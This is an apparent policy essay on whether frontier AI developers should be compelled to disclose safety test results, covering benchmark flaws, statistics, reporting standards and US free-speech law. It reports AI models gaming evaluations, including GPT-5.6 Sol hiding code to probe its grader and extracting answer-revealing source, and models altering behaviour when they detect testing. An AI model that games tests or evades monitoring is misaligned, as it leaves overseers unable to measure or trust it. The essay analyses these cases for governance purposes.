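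None of the proposals was law at the start of December. Wiblin notes in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that they were waiting for the legislature to return on 7 December, and that the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, had pledged to follow through. Illinois's law, which takes effect in January, defines a critical safety incident much as California's does, so a developer there might not have to report an escape like the one in July if nobody was hurt.

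## Whether test results are good enough to base standards on

California's experts want the state to set baseline standards for developers, and supporters of compelled disclosure hope such standards will eventually be based on test results. Critics object that the tests are unreliable, so basing standards on them would give unreliable limits the force of law. Much of the evidence for this objection comes from testers and developers.

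### One model with three scores

In June 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, tried to measure the "50% time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). This is the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. The test had more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

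The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same tools. In one task it hid code in its draft submissions to find out how METR would mark the final one. In another it extracted source code that gave away the expected answer. The result depends on how testers treat these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
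| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work, partly because discarding the attempts that involved cheating left METR with no data on several of the longest tasks. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust.

Suppose a law required extra safeguards for models with a time horizon above 24 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol would be exempt under METR's usual scoring rule but covered under either of the others. The usual rule makes sense for measuring programming skill, but an official worried about hacking might think breaking into the marking system is the skill to count. METR also believes the wording of the instructions affects how often a model cheats, so two testers who agreed on the rule could still get different scores.

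METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of its competitors and could not fully automate AI research. It based this on other scores supplied by OpenAI and on the long-term trend. The judgement seems reasonable, but a company could contest it more easily than a clear score on an agreed test.

### Wrong answers and recognised tests

Tests can also contain mistakes. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems, became a standard measure of coding ability after OpenAI published it in August 2024. OpenAI stopped using it in February 2026. Its paper *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) described the test as increasingly contaminated, meaning that models had seen some of the problems in training. According to The Decoder's article *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, OpenAI also audited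 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had faulty marking that rejected correct solutions.

That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole test. Faulty marking lowers a model's score and memorised answers raise it, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out. OpenAI recommended a harder test, SWE-bench Pro. The share of its public problems that the best models could solve rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited that test for flaws too. Stanford's AI Index for 2026, quoted in Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026), found that tests meant to stay difficult for years were now "saturated in months". Once nearly every new model scores near the maximum, a test can no longer show which is most capable.

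Test results may also mislead if a model can tell that it is being tested. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the test environment. The 2026 International AI Safety Report concluded that models now "distinguish between evaluation and deployment contexts and alter their behaviour accordingly". Volkswagen's diesel cars did the same for years, using software that detected the official emissions test and cut pollution during it. Volkswagen's engineers designed it to do this, but a model may learn to behave differently in tests without anyone intending it.

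The possibility that a model knows it is being tested mostly undermines reassuring results. If a model breaks into a simulated network, it has the ability to do so, whether or not it knew the network was fake. If it refuses or fails, testers can't be sure that it would do the same outside the test.

### Three successes in ten attempts

Even a well-designed test must be run enough times. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a 32-step simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, and it succeeded in three of ten attempts.

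Suppose the law required further safeguards for any model that succeeds more than 20% of the time. Three successes in ten attempts, or 30%, would not establish that a model's true success rate is over that limit. The exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 65%, and any rate in that range is reasonably compatible with the result. If the true rate were 7%, only about one in 40 ten-attempt tests would produce three or more successes. Three or fewer would be equally rare if the true rate were 65%.

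In a test of ten attempts, a model with a true success rate of 20%, exactly at the limit, has about a 32% chance of succeeding three or more times. A model with a rate of 40%, twice the limit, has about a 38% chance of succeeding three times or fewer. So a result of three successes isn't enough to tell whether a model meets the limit.

Testers need about 80 attempts (1.96² × 0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 0.1²) to estimate a success rate of around 30% to within 10 percentage points. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text a model reads and writes) per attempt, so 80 attempts could use 8 billion. If the model still succeeded 30% of the time, the 95% confidence interval would be roughly 20% to 40%, which only just reaches the limit.

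Small samples also make it hard to compare models. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed the same attack in six of ten attempts, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, while the earlier version succeeded in three of ten. If the two versions were equally capable, nine successes in 20 attempts would still be split at least this unevenly more than a third of the time.

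More attempts would reduce the error due to chance, but they wouldn't show how the model would perform with more tokens or against a defended network. AISI found that performance was still improving when the model reached the token limit, so an attacker with a bigger token budget might do better. The simulated network also had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the model might do worse against a well-protected company.

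Even one genuine success in the ten attempts shows that a model can carry out the attack under those conditions. A regulator could therefore require safeguards as soon as a model succeeds, without knowing exactly how often it would succeed.

A regulator could also adopt a strict limit that works with few attempts, such as no successes in 20. A model with a true success rate of 20% would pass that test only about 1% of the time (0.8²⁰), but a safer model with a true rate of 3% would still fail about 46% of the time. Small samples therefore don't rule out a limit, though the choice of limit again depends on who should bear the burden of proof.

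### Different companies, different tests

The case for compelled disclosure depends on comparing one company's models with another's, but companies often run different tests. For biological and chemical risks, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) listed more than ten evaluations of Claude Opus 4 and none of DeepSeek's R1. According to the November edition of the same table, Anthropic ran no tests of chemical risk on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

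Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions that a computer can mark, are the easiest tests to compare. Epoch AI found that they made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological risk tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. But Epoch AI is unsure what a high score implies about the risk of someone making a biological weapon. Trials with human participants come closer to measuring that risk, but they are harder to repeat in the same way at every company.

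Two companies can use the same benchmark and get scores that aren't comparable. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, looked at a virology test that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all used in some form. OpenAI asked its models to pick one correct answer to each question, and its new model o3 scored 59%, the same as the older o1. The test's designers recommend a harder format in which a model must identify every correct answer, and when the designers used that format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A reader of OpenAI's system card would have concluded that the new model knew no more virology than the old one.

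A single company's results are also difficult to compare over time. In an August update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI warned that readers should generally not compare its latest scores directly with those in earlier system cards, because its grading, data and policies change. A law that only required companies to disclose the results of whatever tests they ran would therefore give officials many scores they couldn't rank.

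### What STREAM requires

Better reporting would help outsiders recognise a bad test, though it would not fix the test. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a reporting standard for biological and chemical benchmarks after consulting 23 experts, including some at frontier developers. The standard has 28 criteria in six groups, but no single test has to meet all of them because some are alternatives.

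| Group | What the system card must state |
|---|---|
| Relevance to a threat (3 criteria) | The ability and threat that the test concerns; what score would show that the ability is present or absent; a sample question and answer |
| Design and marking (9) | The number of questions; the answer format and scoring; who wrote the answer key and how they checked it. If people mark the answers: who they are, how they work and how often they agree. If a model does: which model, how it marks, and whether anyone checked its marking |
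| Elicitation (3) | The exact version tested; which safeguards were on and whether testers tried to get round them; the prompts, tools and computing budget |
| Performance (3) | Average or best scores; the margin of error and number of runs; results under other conditions |
| Comparison (5) | If people took the test: who they were, how they scored, and how much time and help they had. If not: the reason, and another point of comparison |
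| Interpretation (5) | The conclusion about risk and the evidence for it; what result would have changed it, and whether staff recorded that beforehand; likely improvement in the near future; how long staff had to consider the results before release; any notable disagreement |

Each criterion is worth one point, or half a point if the card contains only a specified minimum. A developer can leave out hazardous details without losing points if it shows them to an independent body, such as AISI, and includes a statement from that body. McCaslin and colleagues think many criteria take only a few sentences to meet.

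STREAM doesn't yet cover cyber tests, but similar rules for them would have replaced the hypothetical network test's public summary, "an average of about five steps out of ten", with the number of attempts, the margin of error, the computing budget and ideally the best result, which was a complete success.

Reed and colleagues compared the spring 2025 system cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with STREAM. Of the 23 criteria they used, eight were fully met by at least one card for some test, another eight were partly met, and seven were not met by any card. The reporting on any individual test met a smaller share of the criteria that applied to it, even counting those met only in part. The best-reported test in the Gemini card met five of 19, and the best in the Claude card met 11 of 23. The o3 card met 11 of 20 for one test and eight of 22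 for another.

The companies often left out different information. For the virology test, Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals but no human scores for comparison, while the other two gave human scores but no confidence intervals. Reed and colleagues added experts' scores to Google DeepMind's six results and found that the model had beaten the experts on three tests and roughly matched them on the rest, although the experts had taken the virology test in its harder format. The original chart showed only that the model was somewhat better than earlier Gemini models.

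The seven criteria that nobody met included providing a sample question, full details of elicitation, and the results that would have changed the company's conclusion. Officials would particularly need the last, because without it they can't tell whether a company applied any limit at all.

All three cards came out before STREAM, so the comparison does not show that developers broke any rules. The cards were also among the most detailed of their time, so they do not represent the industry as a whole. Reed and his co-authors also helped write the standard they were applying. They thought that reporting was improving, and one later example supports this. In its card for GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI marked statistically significant changes in safety scores with an asterisk. The score for handling hateful content fell by 7.7 percentage points without an asterisk, while the score for sexual content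 fell by 5.1 points with one. Without the asterisks, a reader might have taken the larger drop as stronger evidence of a decline.

STREAM measures only the quality of reporting. A developer could get full marks for a careful description of a useless test.

### Claims that others can check

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, want to limit what developers can conclude from evidence that nobody else has seen. NeurIPS is one of the main machine-learning conferences. Under the proposal, anyone submitting a paper there would list each safety claim in it, its scope and the material needed to check it. How strong the claim could be would depend on who had access to that material:

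- If the prompts, code and scoring rules are public, the paper can make the claim in full.
- If they are too dangerous to publish, a confidential panel or approved auditors can examine them, and the paper can make a strong but qualified claim.
- If nobody outside can see them, the paper can mention the result as context but can't use it to argue that a model is below a danger threshold or fit for release.

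In the network example, a company that did not share its logs could still report two successes in 20 attempts, but it could not say that the model was safe enough to sell.

NeurIPS has no control over system cards, which companies publish without peer review, so the proposal would not directly affect most safety claims. A legislature could apply the same principle to system cards, but it would need reviewers with the skills and secure premises to examine the material. Repeating a test also doesn't show that it measures the right thing, because a faulty answer key gives the same wrong score every time.

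Test questions are kept secret so that developers can't train models on them, but this can make the results harder to check. SecureBio, an organisation that writes and runs biological tests, deals with this by giving companies only overall scores and forbidding them to train on its material. It publishes its own reports alongside the company's where it can, and corrects them if it finds mistakes. If one outside body ran the same secret test on every company's models, officials could compare the scores without publishing the questions. They would have to trust that body's marking or have someone else check it.

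### Which standards can come first

These faults matter most for standards that limit risk. A limit of 20% on successful attacks means little until testers agree on the network, the budget, the number of attempts and what counts as cheating. But a regulator can require companies to report these details now, even if it doesn't know which choices are best. The reports would show whether a company had used a poor method.

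The reports would then help officials write testing standards. Officials could apply several companies' methods to one model and see how much the scores differ. They could also set some rules without much research, such as requiring staff to decide how to treat cheating before they see the results, or requiring an independent check of the answer key. The EU's AI Act already requires developers to use standardised methods, but the International AI Safety Report describes outside assessments as "limited and non-standardised". European officials may therefore have to settle on the methods before they can strictly enforce that requirement.

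Limits on risk would come last, because officials need to know how much a score depends on the method before they can set a limit. METR's highest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was about 24 times its lowest. If reasonable methods still differ that much, whether a model meets a limit within that range would depend mostly on the method used.

This sequence risks delay. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in November 2025 AISI estimated the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and two later models exceeded both trends. At 4.7 months per doubling, if work on reporting and testing took two years, models would by then be completing tasks about 34 times as long. Governments worried about this could set a cautious temporary limit, such as no successes in 20 attempts, and replace it when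 the tests improve.

### Whether industry standards avoid these faults

An industry body would have to use the same tests. SWE-bench Verified was a kind of industry standard, and OpenAI's safety framework relies partly on tracking the abilities that benchmark measured. OpenAI also set the threshold for long-range autonomy in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, but had no definitive test for it. Unreliable tests are therefore a reason for caution about any limit on risk, including one that developers write.

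OpenAI abandoned its own test 18 months after publishing it, which supports the argument that developers can correct mistakes faster than legislators. It also published its reasons, so competitors could stop relying on the test too. But it was not required to publish them, and a developer whose models did unusually well on a faulty test would have less reason to disclose the fault.

Developers also have evidence beyond pre-release tests. METR was reassured about GPT-5.6 Sol partly because OpenAI had monitored its staff's use of the model, caught the model misbehaving and shared the incidents. METR thinks a traditional pre-release test can't establish whether later models are merely getting better at avoiding that monitoring, because testers would need deep access to the company's internal systems. An industry body could ask its members for that access, though a member with something to hide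 could refuse or leave.

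## What compelled disclosure costs and whom it favours

A government can demand access that an industry body can only request. But compulsion may also do harm. Critics of disclosure laws worry most about its effects on testing, secrecy, free speech and competition.

### Whether companies would test less

A company that must disclose bad test results can avoid having any by not testing. Polinsky and Shavell (2010) built an economic model of this problem in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*. In the model, each company sells a product that may harm its customers, and it learns how harmful the product is only if it pays for a test. The price of the test varies between companies. If a company discloses nothing, customers can't tell whether it has a bad result or no result.

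If the law allows silence, companies publish good results and hide bad ones. Testing is then more attractive than it would be under a duty to disclose, because a company that tests can avoid some of the damage from a bad result by hiding it, and a company that doesn't test comes under suspicion anyway.

Suppose 20 developers each have a model that is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. A developer earns $100 million if customers know its model is safe, $16 million if they know it is dangerous, and $49 million if they know it is untested. A test costs $5 million for four of the developers, $12 million for six, and $60 million for the other ten.

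If developers must publish any result they have, a developer that tests its model has an even chance of earning $100 million or $16 million, an average of $58 million. That is $9 million more than an untested model earns, so only the four developers with the cheapest tests run them.

If developers can stay silent, ten of them test. On average, five publish good results and five hide bad ones. That leaves 15 silent developers, ten of which have dangerous models. Suppose customers work this out, so a silent developer earns only $36 million. A test gives an even chance of raising that to $100 million, so it is worth $32 million on average. That is more than the cost of the $12 million tests but less than the cost of the $60 million ones.

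| Rule | Developers that test | Safe models customers learn about | Dangerous models customers learn about | Total cost of tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence allowed | 10 | 5 | 0 | $92 million |
| Any result must be published | 4 | 2 | 2 | $20 million |
| Everyone must test and publish | 20 | 10 | 10 | $692 million |

Under the duty to publish, customers hear about two dangerous models instead of none. But 16 models go untested, so nobody knows which of them are dangerous. Polinsky and Shavell show that either rule can be better for society, depending on the numbers. In their analysis, the advantage of letting firms stay silent is that customers hear more good news and so buy more of the safe products.

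That advantage matters less for frontier models, because the main fear is harm to people who aren't customers. However, an AI developer that finds a dangerous ability can add safeguards, whereas companies in the paper's model can't improve a product after testing it. This difference strengthens the objection, because the five developers with hidden bad results might add safeguards, but a developer that never tested wouldn't know it needed them. The chance to fix a fault also gives developers a reason to test under either rule, so the real drop in testing may be smaller than in the example. The paper is theoretical and can't be used to estimate the size of the drop.

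A duty to test would stop developers from choosing not to test. Polinsky and Shavell accept that if a government could regulate testing perfectly, it should also require companies to disclose the results, but they doubt that regulators know enough to regulate testing well. American bicycle makers, for example, have to test their brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one, and don't have to test how long the cables last. An AI developer could likewise meet a duty to test with a short, cheap test that brought out little of the model's ability. To prevent this, officials would need to specify the effort required or run some of the tests themselves.

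Testing everything would also be expensive. In the example, the ten most expensive tests account for $600 million of the $692 million. Legislators might accept that cost for tests related to biological weapons, but not for tests for minor faults. The EU already requires developers to test the most capable models, but California only requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, so a company there that wants fewer awkward results can promise fewer tests.

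Polinsky and Shavell find that voluntary and mandatory disclosure have the same effect if a company must always compensate its customers in full, because customers then have no reason to worry about the risk. *Products Liability, Signaling and Disclosure* finds that the choice between mandatory disclosure and liability depends partly on whether the company faces substantial liability. Neither result helps much with a catastrophe that would cost more than the developer is worth.

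### What to publish and what to show only to officials

The logs of a successful attack also show how to repeat it. They may contain trade secrets too, such as the tools and prompts a developer uses to get the best out of its models. Tiered disclosure deals with this by giving different readers different amounts of detail. In the network test described earlier, the developer could publish the number of attempts, the success rate and the computing budget without helping a hacker much. Only officials would see the commands the model used.

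*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) sets out such a scheme for models that developers use internally for sensitive work, such as AI research and generating training data. Its 15 questions cover the models' capabilities, uses and safeguards, and the company's own rules.

| Subject | What the public could see | What only officials or trusted outsiders would see |
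|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Broad differences from released models; scores on common benchmarks | Detailed figures on how the company divides its computing power |
| Uses | Kinds of task, such as coding | Where models work in the training process and how independently |
| Safeguards | General or redacted descriptions | Details of monitoring systems and of attempts to defeat them |
| Company rules | Summaries, such as how staff can raise concerns | Which employees have access; details of audits |

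Detailed computing figures may be worth keeping secret even if no attacker could use them. If competitors saw that a developer had suddenly moved much of its computing power to internal research, they might speed up their own. Charnock and colleagues would have developers publish only a general summary, or give the figures to officials in confidence. Some information needs protection only for a while. For example, a developer could tell regulators immediately how an internal model is related to its other models, and tell the public after a short delay.

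If companies won't answer all 15 questions, Charnock and colleagues would start with four:

- what worrying behaviour the company monitors, and how it would respond;
- how the internal models' abilities differ from those of public models;
- what safeguards are in place;
- what share of changes to the training of frontier models a human expert reviews, and how.

They suggest a report at least every 90 days, or sooner if the company's use of these models changes significantly.

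Private access can also make a model safer. Charnock and colleagues describe how David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses. Publishing the details of those systems might have let a malicious attacker find the weaknesses first.

Tiered disclosure helps less when the secret is merely embarrassing. Charnock and colleagues concede that pressure to publish could discourage developers from examining their own practices closely, the same problem Polinsky and Shavell identify. Confidential review reduces public embarrassment, but a company may still fear what regulators will do. The proposal also lets developers decide for now what belongs in each tier, so a company could label a bad result a security risk, much as it could when redacting a report under SB 53.

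Giving officials a copy of a dangerous test log creates another copy that someone could steal, and a small state office may protect its files less well than the developer does. Officials could instead read the most dangerous material at the developer's offices, though they would find it harder to study at length there.

### Compelled speech

In the United States, a disclosure law must also comply with the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech by people and companies.

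In 2024, California lost an important compelled-disclosure case over AB 587, a 2022 law that required social media companies with at least $100 million in annual revenue to report to the attorney general twice a year. A company had to state whether its terms of service defined six kinds of content, including hate speech, disinformation and foreign political interference, and provide any definitions. It also had to describe its policies on each and count the posts it had flagged and acted on. A company that left out or misrepresented required information risked a penalty of up to $15,000 per violation per day.

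X sued, and the outcome depended on how strictly the courts would examine the law. Courts are lenient when a government requires a business to give "purely factual and uncontroversial" information as part of its commercial speech. They apply strict scrutiny to most other compelled speech, which means the government must show that the law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it. The trial judge chose the lenient test and refused to block the law.

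The appeals court reversed that decision. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), Judge Milan Smith reasoned that a company reveals its opinion on a contested political question when it reports how it defines hate speech. The state called the law a transparency measure, but Smith replied that the relevant question was "transparency into what?" California didn't argue that the law could survive strict scrutiny.

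The ruling was preliminary and covered only the parts of the law tied to the six categories. Smith left open whether California could require companies to report their terms of service and explain in general how they enforce them. He also distinguished California's law from laws in Texas and Florida that required information about moderation but not about particular controversial topics.

Requiring developers to disclose safety test results seems easier to defend in court than requiring platforms to disclose moderation policies. Whether a model reached the database in two of 20 attempts is a fact about a product, and it doesn't reveal the developer's politics. A statement that the remaining risk is acceptable is closer to an opinion. A law that requires results in a standard form may therefore be legally safer than one that requires companies to explain their views on risk, even though it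 is more intrusive.

The same distinction came up in January 2026, when the appeals court heard a challenge to California's climate disclosure laws. According to FBT Gibbons' *After Ninth Circuit's SB 261 Oral Argument*, the judges tested where to draw the line between standardised data and narratives that depend on a company's judgement. *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026) reports that the court has recently upheld disclosure laws on climate change and on drug prices.

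A less favourable precedent for AI disclosure is NetChoice v. Bonta. In August 2024, the same appeals court blocked a California requirement that online platforms write reports assessing the risk of exposing children to harmful but lawful material. The think tank AEI quotes the court's objection that this "deputizes covered businesses into serving as censors for the State". So a law isn't safe from challenge just because it calls the required document a risk assessment. Tests of hacking or pathogen design are fairly remote from censorship, but a developer could make a similar argument against a duty to report how well its model persuades people of political views.

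The most relevant pending case concerns AB 2013, the California law that requires summaries of training data. Elon Musk's company xAI sued, arguing that the law forces it to speak and makes it give up trade secrets in violation of the Fifth Amendment, which limits the government's power to take private property (Sokhansanj, 2026, *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*). Tiered disclosure might also weaken this kind of claim, because a trade secret shared with officials in confidence keeps more of its value than a published one.

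In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused xAI's request to block AB 2013, California's training data disclosure law, while the case continued. He criticised the company's "resort to generalizations and hypotheticals", according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). But he thought xAI had shown "a distinct possibility" of winning, MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) reports. A company needs more than a possibility to get an early injunction. The law firm Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* notes that the refusal wasn't a finding that the law is constitutional.

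xAI appealed. Whitmer and Rashkovich (2026), in *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?*, defend the law as the equivalent of an ingredient label. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation that might be expected to distrust compelled speech, also took California's side. In its brief, which Knight First Amendment Institute's *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built* summarises, it argued that governments should have substantial leeway to require accurate and useful information about commercial products.

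The appeal judges seemed sceptical of xAI at a hearing on 18 November, according to Atkins, but they had published no decision by 28 November (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). A broad victory for xAI would also put safety reports at risk. If California won, the case would still have to go to trial, and the ruling wouldn't bind the federal courts that hear cases from New York and Illinois.

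### Whether the rules protect large companies

OpenAI's changes of position have made some people suspicious of its motives. It opposed SB 1047 in 2024, as did other large technology companies. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) writes in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that the company also lobbied against SB 53 the following year. According to The Next Web, OpenAI supported SB 53 only after Newsom signed it, and has since backed stricter laws in New York and Illinois. After the Hugging Face attack, it also asked California to toughen SB 53. On 9 September 2026 it called for mandatory national safety rules, according to Reuters. Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, had already said he wanted a national law with a mechanism for pausing development.

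Miles Brundage, who used to run policy research at OpenAI, welcomed "commonsense guardrails" but noted that some of the companies now asking for regulation had tried to overturn most state AI laws less than a year earlier. Darren Kimura, the chief executive of AI Squared, thinks the rules OpenAI wants could become a "moat" that protects established developers. Smaller competitors would have to pay for more staff, monitoring technology and internal reviews. OpenAI made the same point to Newsom in 2025, when it wanted fewer state rules: "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot."

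OpenAI also has a less sinister reason to want a law that binds everyone. It says its new security measures have caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Its competitors can avoid both unless a law requires similar measures. Such a law would help OpenAI, but it would also make its competitors' models harder to misuse or lose control of. Kimura himself told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the rules could both favour OpenAI and be necessary.

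The argument that disclosure rules protect large developers from smaller rivals is hard to apply to SB 53 as it stands. The law covers only developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, and most of its duties apply only to those with more than $500 million in revenue. If an advanced chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent, reaching 10²⁶ operations would take about 70 million chip-hours and cost about $140 million. A typical start-up can't afford that, but the cost will fall as chips improve, so a fixed threshold would gradually reach smaller companies.

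There is little evidence on what compliance costs. Charnock and colleagues don't estimate it for their own proposal, but they expect most of the expense to come at the start, when a company first lists its internal models and sets up its reporting. After that, it could reuse much of what it already writes for system cards. If a developer needed ten extra people at $400,000 each, that would cost $4 million a year, which is 0.8% of revenue for a company at California's $500 million threshold and 0.008% for one with $50 billion. The cost would be small for both, though a hundred times larger for the smaller company as a share of revenue.

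Preparing a report costs much less than monitoring every training run or building stronger security. OpenAI's complaint about "great cost" concerned security measures, which it says also need a lot of computing power. The moat argument is therefore stronger against the requirements that OpenAI asked California to add than against a duty to disclose results. Even those requirements would not apply to most small developers unless legislators lowered the thresholds.

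The Trump administration makes a related argument about state laws. The Department of Justice's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026) quotes the president's claim that 50 different sets of rules would make compliance harder, "particularly for start-ups". This is a fair criticism of laws without size thresholds, such as AB 2013, but it applies less well to the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, which exempt most start-ups and share much of their text.

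Not all large developers want disclosure laws. Besides fighting AB 2013, xAI has sued over a Colorado law that imposes disclosure and other duties on AI used in decisions such as mortgage lending and hiring. The federal government joined the Colorado case on xAI's side, but it objects mainly to the law's treatment of discrimination, according to the Department of Justice's *Justice Department Intervenes in xAI Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination*.

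The largest companies could still shape the rules under self-regulation. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are designing the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI, and all three commented on the White House's testing framework before most other developers had seen it. Such a body could choose tests that only its founders can afford, or set requirements that their products already meet. If customers and insurers then expected any responsible developer to meet those standards, a small competitor would have to comply, with no legal exemption for its size. It could testify against a bill or challenge a statute in court, but it would have little influence over a private standard unless the founders gave it a vote or it brought an expensive antitrust suit.
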